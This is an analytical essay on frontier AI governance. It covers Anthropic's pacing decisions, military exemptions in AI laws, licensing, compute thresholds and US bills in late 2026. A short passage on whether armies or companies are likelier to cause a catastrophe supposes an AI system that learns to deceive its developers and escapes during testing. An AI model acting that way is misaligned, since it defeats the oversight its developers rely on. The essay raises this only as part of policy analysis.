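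In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the company's "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible, so that competition for staff and customers leads other companies to copy them. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then almost always become more interested in it. He concedes that the strategy works better when Anthropic leads the field, and that leading also speeds the field up.

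Alexander's ranking doesn't quite justify this position, because he would race only after failing to get a mutual pause. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI has great benefits, authoritarian states must not build it first, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe people couldn't build it safely.

Amodei wants a slower race. He first called for one in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that risk prevention needed time to keep up with AI's abilities. He has since proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company, and would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. He also wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls, the sort of unequal restraint that Buterin objects to. In *On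 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Nate Soares, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, sets a different test for companies in Anthropic's position. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he isn't sure what is right when others are racing too, but he is sure that anyone who chooses to build superintelligence must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, Amodei earns credit for the laws he has proposed but falls short when he is evasive. Soares reports that Amodei changed the subject when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans.

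### The six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

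The delay will probably slow AI progress by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that dangerous capabilities will arrive a median of two to three days later. That is about 5 to 7% of the time Anthropic gave up, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because research continues while the big training run is on hold.

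Another Anthropic commitment could matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. If it kept doing this throughout the period when AI was speeding up AI research, the forecasters expect that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

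These decisions are modest evidence that a leading company will give up time for safety. But Anthropic made them before the stage Plan C addresses, when its systems would be close to superintelligence and waiting another month could make it lose the race. The lead may also be too short to be much use. A pause by the careful companies can last only until the nearest company outside the agreement catches up, which might take a few months if one American competitor stayed out. The careful companies could use the whole lead over China only if every American frontier company joined them. CA23 expects Anthropic's usable lead to be less than a month.

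Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Supporters of Plan C can reply that AI systems would do much of the safety research by then. If AI made the research ten times faster, a three-month pause would yield two and a half years of work. Lifland has allowed for help from AI and still doesn't believe a solution is a year or two away. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. It should resume only if the talks fail, and then go as slowly as it can without losing. This is close to Irving's conditional pause, except that a country would pause instead of a company.

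Plan C also relies on a company being willing to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which is a reason to doubt that it would stop, though the November delay is evidence that it would. Anthropic's leaders made both decisions themselves, and under Plan C they would also decide whether to stop.

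## Do AI rules that exempt militaries miss the most dangerous actors?

A law could take the decision about when to stop away from company leaders, but Buterin doubts that it would restrain militaries, the actors he fears most. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a version of his second d/acc essay, he calls armed forces the most likely cause of a superintelligence catastrophe. He writes that militaries have done terrible things and made mistakes in biosafety over the past half-century, and that they are quickly adopting AI, as in Ukraine and Gaza. He also writes that any government's safety rules will by default exempt its own armed forces and the companies that work closely with them. In an online exchange reported by ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, he raised the same concern about other powerful institutions that can exempt themselves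 from rules that apply to everyone else.

The argument contains three claims that people can accept or reject separately:

- Safety laws exempt militaries and their contractors.
- Militaries are the likeliest source of a catastrophe.
- Rules with such exemptions therefore do little good, or even do harm.

Buterin does not go as far as the last claim. He tells readers to use the problem as a guide to writing better rules, and he supports legal liability for AI harms while admitting that it would not cover armed forces.

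### What the laws leave out

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organization sells or uses them, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. A private contractor therefore gets the same exemption as an army, as Buterin says.

The word "exclusively" makes the exemption narrower than he suggests. A company that sells the same system to banks and to an army must still follow the Act. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, part of the law's official explanation, adds that a military system comes under the Act if it is later used for civilian purposes or policing. But a model built only for an army would be exempt, however powerful it was.

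Negotiators agreed on the exemption's wording in the final stages of their talks. A post on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, argues that the exemption may have less effect than it seems to, because other laws still apply, a future court ruling could narrow it, and officials may struggle to separate national security from public security.

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives a legal reason for the military exemption, which could otherwise look self-serving. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, so EU legislators had little authority over national armies. The recital also says that international law is the better place for rules on lethal force, but international law has no specific rules on military AI.

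A similar limit shaped the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with 46 member countries. Under the *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), countries need not apply the convention to work that protects their national security, but they are still supposed to respect human rights law and democratic institutions in that work. National defence is excluded entirely, without that condition. European Commission (2025) officials, in a proposal on the convention, trace this exclusion to the Council of Europe's Statute, which has kept defence outside the organization's remit since 1949. The drafters therefore could not easily have covered armies even if every government had wanted them to.

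Another exclusion in the same article may matter more for superintelligence. The convention does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A superintelligence might escape control before anyone released it. This exclusion benefits companies as much as militaries, so a law can miss the most dangerous stage of development even if it has no military exemption.

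American law varies more. California's 2025 law on frontier developers does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions, as originally passed, went further by exempting companies from its duties when they worked under a Defense Department contract, unless the system helped decide who got a job or a home. That is close to Buterin's description, though the Colorado law was written to address discrimination rather than catastrophes. The Constitution would have prevented either state from regulating the US Army directly.

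Congress has authority over the armed forces, so the United States has less excuse for exempting them from AI rules. Under both Biden and Trump, White House guidance on how federal agencies use AI left out national security systems. The Biden administration wrote a separate framework for those systems in 2024. Trump's June 2026 framework is voluntary, so an exemption from it would make little difference.

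Buterin is largely right about the laws, but militaries exempt from civilian rules may still have rules of their own. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, required senior officials to review most new systems before development and again before use. Designs had to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The deputy secretary of defense could waive the review in an urgent case, which shows a weakness of self-regulation, since the organization that wants the weapon also decides when to set the rules aside.

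### Secrecy and procurement

Removing the written exemptions would not fully solve the problem. An inspector without a security clearance cannot enter a classified data centre, and an employee who describes what happens there may go to prison. To enforce a law against the armed forces, a regulator would need cleared staff, a right of entry and somebody to report to when the government was breaking the rules.

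Courts can create military exemptions too. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash, the US Supreme Court held that a maker of military equipment generally escapes state-law liability for a design flaw if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of any dangers that the maker knew about and the government did not. The Court created this rule without a statute, reasoning that lawsuits over such flaws would interfere with the government's choices about military design. AI developers with defence contracts could try the same argument, though it would be hard to apply to a neural network, because nobody can specify its behaviour precisely.

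Governments can also get around rules for the public by buying separate models. ForkLog quotes a participant in Buterin's exchange who pointed to the models Anthropic makes for governments. Anthropic announced these in June 2025, saying that they refused less often when working with classified material. There is good reason for this, since intelligence analysts have to read about weapons and attacks, but it makes the safeguards on a public model a poor guide to the version a government uses.

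Armed forces mostly buy frontier AI from companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Contract terms can restrict what a military does with AI where the law does not. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but in February 2026 Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

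This dispute complicates both sides of the argument about centralization. Anthropic could refuse because it was a private company, and a national project under government command would have had much less freedom to do so. But the Pentagon could turn to a competitor. Having several suppliers gives more people the chance to object, but no single objection can stop the customer. A law that set the same limits for every supplier would be stronger than one company's terms, but it would help only if it covered military uses.

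### The biosafety comparison

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most obvious example of the incidents Buterin mentions, though he does not say which ones he has in mind. The Soviet Union was one of three sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and bans the development and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. After signing it, the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

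On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak. Ken Alibek, once a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it.

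The case supports Buterin's view of what armed forces can do. A military pursued weapons that could have started a pandemic, made a basic mistake with one of them, and lied about it for years. Secrecy made the accident worse because doctors in the city did not know what they were treating.

However, the case gives little support to his point about exemptions, because the convention did not exempt armed forces and the Soviet Union broke it anyway. The convention provided for no inspections, and a country that suspected a violation could complain only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. An AI treaty with no military exemptions would fail in the same way if it also lacked inspections.

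One government's conduct also cannot show that militaries are generally worse than everyone else. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. Civilian institutions have had serious leaks as well. A university laboratory in Birmingham, England, was probably the source of the last fatal case of smallpox, in 1978. In 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used out-of-date disinfectant and released bacteria that infected more than 10,000 people with brucellosis. Gain-of-function research, Buterin's own example from the pandemic, is largely government-funded civilian work.

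Militaries' record with nuclear technology is similarly mixed. American bombers crashed with nuclear bombs on board several times during the Cold War. In some crashes the bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered radioactive material, but in eight decades no accident has set off a nuclear explosion. The US Navy has run reactors at sea since the 1950s without a reactor accident, while the Soviet navy had several fatal ones. These differences suggest that training, discipline and honesty about failures matter more than whether a military is in charge.

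### Is an army more likely than a company to cause the catastrophe?

Companies currently build the most capable models, and armed forces mostly rent or adapt them. If the danger comes from training, this is a strong objection to Buterin's ranking. If a system learned to deceive its developers and escaped during a test, it would probably escape from a company's data centre, and the military officers who had planned to buy it would have played no part in the failure.

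His ranking is more plausible if the danger comes from how people use the systems. An army may want to give an AI control of weapons and train it to deceive an enemy, while a bank has little reason to do either. An army at war may be unable to switch off a system that behaves strangely, since doing so could mean losing a battle. Commanders who worry that the enemy will automate first also have a stronger reason to hurry than companies competing for customers.

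Even if militaries are not the most likely source of a catastrophe now, they could become so if governments centralize AI. Aschenbrenner's plan would move frontier training into the institutions that Buterin distrusts most, and laws like the EU's would exempt systems built there purely for national security. A government that wanted to avoid a safety law could also move the most dangerous work into such a project.

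The companies and the military are also growing closer without merging. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth had set up Project Meridian to study which technologies the armed forces will need in future wars. Its directors include Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril. SpaceXAI develops frontier models, so Musk is advising the Pentagon on what to acquire while leading a possible supplier. That is some evidence for Buterin's worry about companies with close government ties, although advising the Pentagon does not exempt a company from any law.

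Some militaries have taken appalling risks in their biological programs, but companies currently have most of the opportunities to make the first fatal mistake with AI. This evidence is not enough to estimate how likely either is to make one. Buterin's claim is a reasonable warning about where AI development may be heading, but he has not shown that an army is more likely than a company to lose control of a superintelligence.

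### Would partial rules help or harm?

Even if Buterin is right about militaries, rules for companies could still reduce the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and that militaries account for 8 percentage points and companies for 2. A law that halves the companies' share would lower the total to 9%, a small benefit.

The law would do harm only if it also raised the military share by more than one point, or an eighth. If companies instead accounted for 8 points and militaries for 2, halving the companies' share would remove 4 points, and the military share would have to triple to cancel the gain. The more dangerous militaries are to begin with, the smaller the percentage increase in their share that would make a law exempting them backfire.

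A law that exempts the military could increase military risk. Researchers and chips might move to defence contracts, where companies could do work that the law forbids elsewhere. The public might think the government had dealt with the problem and stop pressing for further action. If civilian developers had to slow down while the armed forces did not, the state could end up with much stronger AI than anyone else.

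This last possibility matters most to d/acc supporters because it would concentrate power even if every military system worked as intended. ForkLog reports that Buterin thinks a catastrophe is more likely if there is only one superintelligent agent. A rule that held back everyone except one army would make it easier to end up with only one. Rulers might also no longer need soldiers, who once limited them by refusing orders.

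A law that exempts militaries could still reduce military risk. Armed forces buy models that companies have trained, so a rule that made companies test a model before selling it would also improve the version an army received. Better security at the company would protect both the commercial and military versions from theft. This works only if the rule applies before the company makes a separate military version. A rule about how customers use a model would not help in the same way, because the army's uses would be exempt.

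Supporters of partial rules can also point out that almost every law begins with gaps. A government that has trained inspectors and agreed on tests for companies will find it easier to extend them to defence contractors. Buterin needs a similar argument to defend his support for liability, which armed forces would escape, so he cannot reject another proposal just because it has the same gap. His proposal for a temporary worldwide cut in computing power is a better answer, because it would act on hardware that armies also use and would be harder for them to avoid.

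### Treaties and civilian control

Domestic laws usually exempt a country's own soldiers, but arms-control treaties exist mainly to restrain them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no general exemption for armies and gives an international agency the right to inspect. By July 2023 the agency had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member countries had declared. Treaties can therefore bind armed forces when inspectors know what to look for. Members can still cheat, as Syria did when it used chemical weapons after joining.

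Chemical weapons may have been comparatively easy to give up because the major powers had more useful weapons. Superintelligence might give one country an advantage over all the rest, so a government would have far more to gain from keeping a secret project and more reason to suspect others of having one. An AI treaty would need stronger inspections than the chemical weapons treaty, at least of the large data centres that frontier training now requires.

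A civilian international project such as MAGIC would also restrict militaries, because its ban on large training runs elsewhere would cover its members' own armed forces. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that a single central project might delay the militarization of AI, because countries would feel less pressure to put AI into every part of their armed forces. He thought everyone could agree that militarization might lead in a bad direction, and Buterin replied that it was already doing so.

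This is probably the best argument for centralization on Buterin's own terms, since it uses a monopoly to disarm the people he considers most dangerous. Its weakness is that a civilian organization can still work for an army. In 1947 the United States moved its nuclear programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which gave elected officials more control over the bombs. Within twenty years, the commission had built up the American stockpile from about a dozen weapons to more than 30,000.

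An international project would therefore need rules about what its members could take from it. If the United States ran the day-to-day work, as MacAskill proposes, American officials might be able to use the project's systems for intelligence or weapons design while the project remained officially civilian. Partner countries would have a motive to stop this, a check that a national project would lack. But members might also agree to use the systems against countries outside the project, which would have no vote.

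### What governments did in late 2026

The EU's justification for its exemption assumes that international law will deal with military AI. Countries had a chance to start on this in November 2026, when they met in Geneva for UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human involvement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that they agreed on November 21 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They did not commit to making it binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

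About 100 countries supported legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks took place under a weapons convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any member could block an agreement. Brazil and six other countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control, but they did not succeed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the outcome a "significant achievement".

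The outcome counts both for and against Buterin. Around 100 governments were willing to bind their armed forces, which contradicts the idea that governments always exempt their militaries. But the United States, where the strongest models come from, was not among them, and a treaty that the leading military powers refuse to join would not restrict the most dangerous programmes. The willing countries could sign an agreement without the others, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and five of Russia's neighbours have since left it because they fear an invasion.

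Those neighbours had a serious reason, which also applies to autonomous weapons. A treaty that only a smaller country obeyed would help its attacker. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that Ukraine, without a real navy, had cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Cheap unmanned weapons can help a smaller country survive, which is what d/acc supporters want from defensive technology. Buterin remains wary of military technology in general, but his example shows why even a government that shares his fears might refuse to give it up first.

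The Geneva talks also addressed a narrower problem than superintelligence. An army could obey a complete ban on autonomous weapons while training a superintelligence to plan campaigns or break into computers. The result of the talks is still discouraging evidence about governments' willingness to accept limits, because autonomous weapons are much easier to define than superintelligence.

The United States is reorganizing its armed forces to use more autonomous weapons. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the services. Vincent reported that Hegseth cited Ukraine as proof that armies need a system built to adapt quickly, and that he wanted engineers, entrepreneurs and soldiers to improve the weapons together in short cycles. Short cycles could produce better equipment, but they leave less time to discover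 how a system behaves in situations its designers did not expect.

A Pentagon memo of November 30 set the timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Officials plan to send the president their choice of commander by January 7 and to have the command operating by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by quickly building large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. The command will be responsible for drones and robots, and the plan does not call for it to train its own frontier model.

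A new command could still be subject to strict rules, and Congress has a chance to write them because creating a command of this kind requires legislation. The Pentagon intends to discuss the powers it wants with Congress by the end of December, and legislators could ask for independent testing or public reports of accidents in return. If Congress does not act in time, according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

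## Why does d/acc object to licensing and compute thresholds?

Licensing is the strictest rule for civilian developers short of merging them. It would leave several companies in business, but d/acc supporters have reason to object because whoever issues the licences decides who may compete, and because the thresholds for needing one go out of date.

### How a licence would work

OpenAI openly favoured licensing powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. That May, Sam Altman proposed at a Senate hearing that an agency license AI work above a certain scale and revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety standards. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called for an independent body to license companies building general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To qualify, a company would have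 to manage its risks, test models before releasing them and report incidents.

A full licensing regime could require developers to get permission both before training a model and before releasing it. Before training, a developer would tell the regulator how much computing power it planned to use and how it would protect the weights. After training, testers would check whether the model could escape its developers' control or help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. The regulator could then approve the release, refuse it or attach conditions. The regime would also need someone to hear appeals. In the LessWrong discussion *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, about a 2024 licensing bill, one commenter wanted experts to decide on technical grounds and judges to step in only to keep the process fair.

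Computing power is a convenient trigger for regulation because a developer can estimate how much a training run will need before there is a model to test, and the cloud company can check the estimate. Once the model is finished, a regulator can test what it does instead of guessing from the size of the training run.

Under a licensing system, a developer must wait for approval, so a slow or hostile regulator can stop it by doing nothing. Many other safety laws, such as those that require a company to publish a safety plan or report accidents, let it enter the market without permission, although it may pay a fine if it breaks the rules. Some proposals fall in between, letting a developer go ahead unless an official blocks the model.

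### Fewer companies, and more power over them

Licensing costs weigh most on small developers. If an application cost $20 million in testing and legal work, it would take 1% of a $2 billion budget but half of a $40 million one. The regulator also has reason to be stricter than the risks justify, because everyone will blame it for a disaster it allowed and few people will notice a useful model it refused. Buterin makes a similar complaint about American drug regulators.

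The power to refuse a license also lets officials demand things that have nothing to do with safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including limits on a model's output. It points to China, where the government can veto AI products and control the information they give people.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, describes two hypothetical abuses. Officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested.

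Public rules, written reasons and appeals to a court would make such abuses harder, and the Center for American Progress wants Congress to require safeguards like these. It still thinks the government may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. D/acc supporters can accept that these safeguards would help and still worry about an administration that ignored them. Also, if a court took a year to overturn a refusal, the company's model might be out of date by then.

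### When companies help write the rules

Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 fits this pattern, since it was one of the few companies that could easily have met the requirements. But a company that sincerely thought its technology was dangerous would have supported licensing too. A year later, OpenAI opposed California's much lighter SB 1047, so it did not support every rule that might burden a smaller competitor.

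Companies can also use their influence to make rules too weak. In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. If he is right, a licensing agency that relied on the leading companies for expertise might keep newcomers out and go easy on the companies it had approved.

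It may also be hard to persuade the public to accept licensing. Buterin's followers preferred a ten-year delay to any monopoly, and people may see a short list of approved companies as a monopoly, though that is not quite fair if anyone can get a licence by passing the same tests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a poll which found that American voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, so they may be more receptive to licensing than Buterin's followers. But voters could want a slowdown without trusting an agency to choose who may continue.

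### SB 1047 and the $100 million threshold

In his 2025 essay, Buterin focused on thresholds and used California's SB 1047 as his example. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and versions of them that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune (train further for a particular purpose). Developers would have had to test these models before release and could have been liable if they took too little care.

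SB 1047 did not require anyone to get a licence. Mowshowitz read the whole bill for his *Guide to SB 1047* and concluded it was the best "light-touch" bill anyone was ever going to get. Buterin's objection to it therefore applies to any law with a threshold, including laws that only require companies to publish reports.

Buterin disagreed with the many critics who said SB 1047 threatened open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He said the threshold was so high that even Meta's Llama 3 might have fallen below it. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version, well under the 10^26 that was among the final bill's requirements.

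In retrospect, he was bothered that the bill "overfits", a term from statistics for a model that matches old data so closely that it fails on new data. His first example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just trained its V3 model for a reported $6 million or so. His second was that newer models such as OpenAI's o1 were shifting computation from training to use. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so a developer can get better results by spending more on each answer, and a threshold based on training costs doesn't count that spending.

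Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto, saying that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. Mowshowitz didn't believe him, and argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that a bill covering more models would have been even more likely to be vetoed. He may be right about Newsom's motives, but the objection could still be correct.

The drafters of SB 1047 had partly anticipated that algorithms would improve. An early version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. As algorithms improved, it would have covered models trained with less and less computing. Amendments removed that provision and added a requirement that a covered model cost more than $100 million to train. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz complained that the bill would now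 get weaker every year. If the price of computing halved every two years, $100 million would buy four times as many operations after four years, and developers could train much larger models without being covered.

### What the DeepSeek figure leaves out

A newcomer with $6 million could not have built DeepSeek's V3 model from scratch. DeepSeek put the training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The company said this covered only the official training run, not its earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, the cost of buying the cluster's 2,048 chips, and the cost of developing R1, another DeepSeek model whose outputs V3 was partly trained on.

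These omissions weaken the claim that frontier AI had become cheap, but they are a weak defense of the threshold. SB 1047 would have counted the market price of the computing used in training, which is close to what DeepSeek reported. By that measure, V3 cost about an eighteenth of the $100 million limit.

V3 would also have been far below the limit on operations. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters active at each step by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For V3 this gives

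6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

about a thirtieth of 10^26.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the threshold is for. V3 roughly matched the best ordinary chatbots of mid-2024, which larger companies had already released, but it was behind o1. If the danger comes mainly from abilities no model has had before, the companies spending the most will probably reach them first, and a high threshold will cover those companies. But if a model that can help make a biological weapon is dangerous whenever someone trains it, later and cheaper models with that ability matter as much as the first. A threshold that covers only the first model then delays the danger until a cheaper one matches it, perhaps a year or less later.

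### Can lawmakers keep thresholds up to date?

Supporters of thresholds can reply that a law need not fix a number forever. LawAI, a legal research group, told a California working group that any threshold will eventually cover too few models, too many, or both, so laws need a way to update it. It noted that the final draft of SB 1047 largely lacked one. By contrast, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but lets the European Commission change that number and designate models below it that are just as capable.

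Lawmakers could also base the threshold on the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier laws should cover large developers, whatever models they build. A test based on a company's total spending would include much of what DeepSeek's figure left out, and a company could not avoid it by moving computation from training to use. But the test would still not cover a small company that copied a dangerous model cheaply.

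High thresholds spare small developers, at least at first. A California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier law, to avoid burdening start-ups, according to the committee's analysis. The final law raised the test to $500 million for the heaviest duties. A June 2026 federal draft would exempt any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the draft with state laws.

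Making thresholds easier to update, though, again raises d/acc's concern about power. A threshold that only legislators can change will often be years out of date, but officials who can change it quickly can also decide which companies to regulate, and may use that power against a company that has annoyed them. Cheaper training makes this harder to avoid, because a regulator determined to cover every dangerous model would have to keep lowering the threshold until it reached small companies and university laboratories. A threshold in a law that only requires reports is less worrying, because it makes developers do some paperwork without giving the regulator much power over them.

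### Nuclear power and aviation

Democracies that already license dangerous technologies are good counterexamples to any claim that licensing naturally leads to despotism. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial reactor, and the Federal Aviation Administration must certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers. Commercial flying has become very safe under such rules.

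The records of nuclear and aviation licensing are less reassuring on competition and regulatory capture. Companies have finished only three new power reactors in the United States since 1996, though cheap gas and high construction costs are partly to blame. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, and the cost of designing one would keep the number of manufacturers small even without certification. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

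AI licensing could also give officials a power that aviation regulators, whose decisions affect travel, don't have. Officials who set conditions for a general-purpose model may affect what millions of people can ask it and what answers they get. A regulator could avoid much of this by testing only for a few specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but a test for loss of control would be harder to define that narrowly.

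### Which frontier AI laws exist in late 2026?

No US law currently requires developers to get a general licence before training or releasing a frontier model. Two proposals in Congress would require one, and the Trump administration has used other powers to similar effect.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements | Permission needed first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | No |
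| EU AI Act | In force | Notify the Commission, test models, reduce serious risks | No, but officials can restrict a model later |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Offer the government early access | Officially no |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Publish reports, undergo outside audits | No, but officials could block a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Admit government evaluators, meet safety standards | No separate licence, but officials could block release |
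| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Pass an evaluation | Yes, before release |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Proposed | Follow a new agency's safety rules | Yes, before development |

Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime. They consider the bipartisan SAFE AI Act stronger overall. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, as Amodei also proposes, and let the commerce secretary stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities. A company would have to pass government tests before using a model, even internally, so the requirement would differ little from a licence in practice.

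Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version would have the government license auditors, not developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about that version, explains that developers would have to publish reports if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Annual audits would apply only to developers that also had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI over three years.

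The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) shows how officials can get the effect of a licence without a licensing law. A developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. This avoids the DeepSeek problem, because a cheap model with dangerous skills would qualify. But the public can't check the tests, and the agency running them is part of the military, which Buterin trusts least.

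The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the order Trump signed on June 2 could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the president could not lawfully have required a licence without authority from a statute. But export controls on Anthropic's models came on June 12, only ten days after the order, and the public lost access to the models.

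Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a wider release. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which rarely agrees with the Center for American Progress, also calls the arrangement a licensing system in disguise. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

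This is close to what d/acc supporters fear from licensing, and it happened under an order that disclaims any intention to license. But supporters of a formal licence can also draw a good argument from it. If officials will block models anyway, a statute with public criteria and a right of appeal might restrain them more than no statute would.

The administration's agreement with the companies is more open but has no legal force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, but they did not agree on a date by which the auditors must finish. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it, whereas DeepSeek released V3 only three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

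## Can liability and a global hardware pause replace centralized control?

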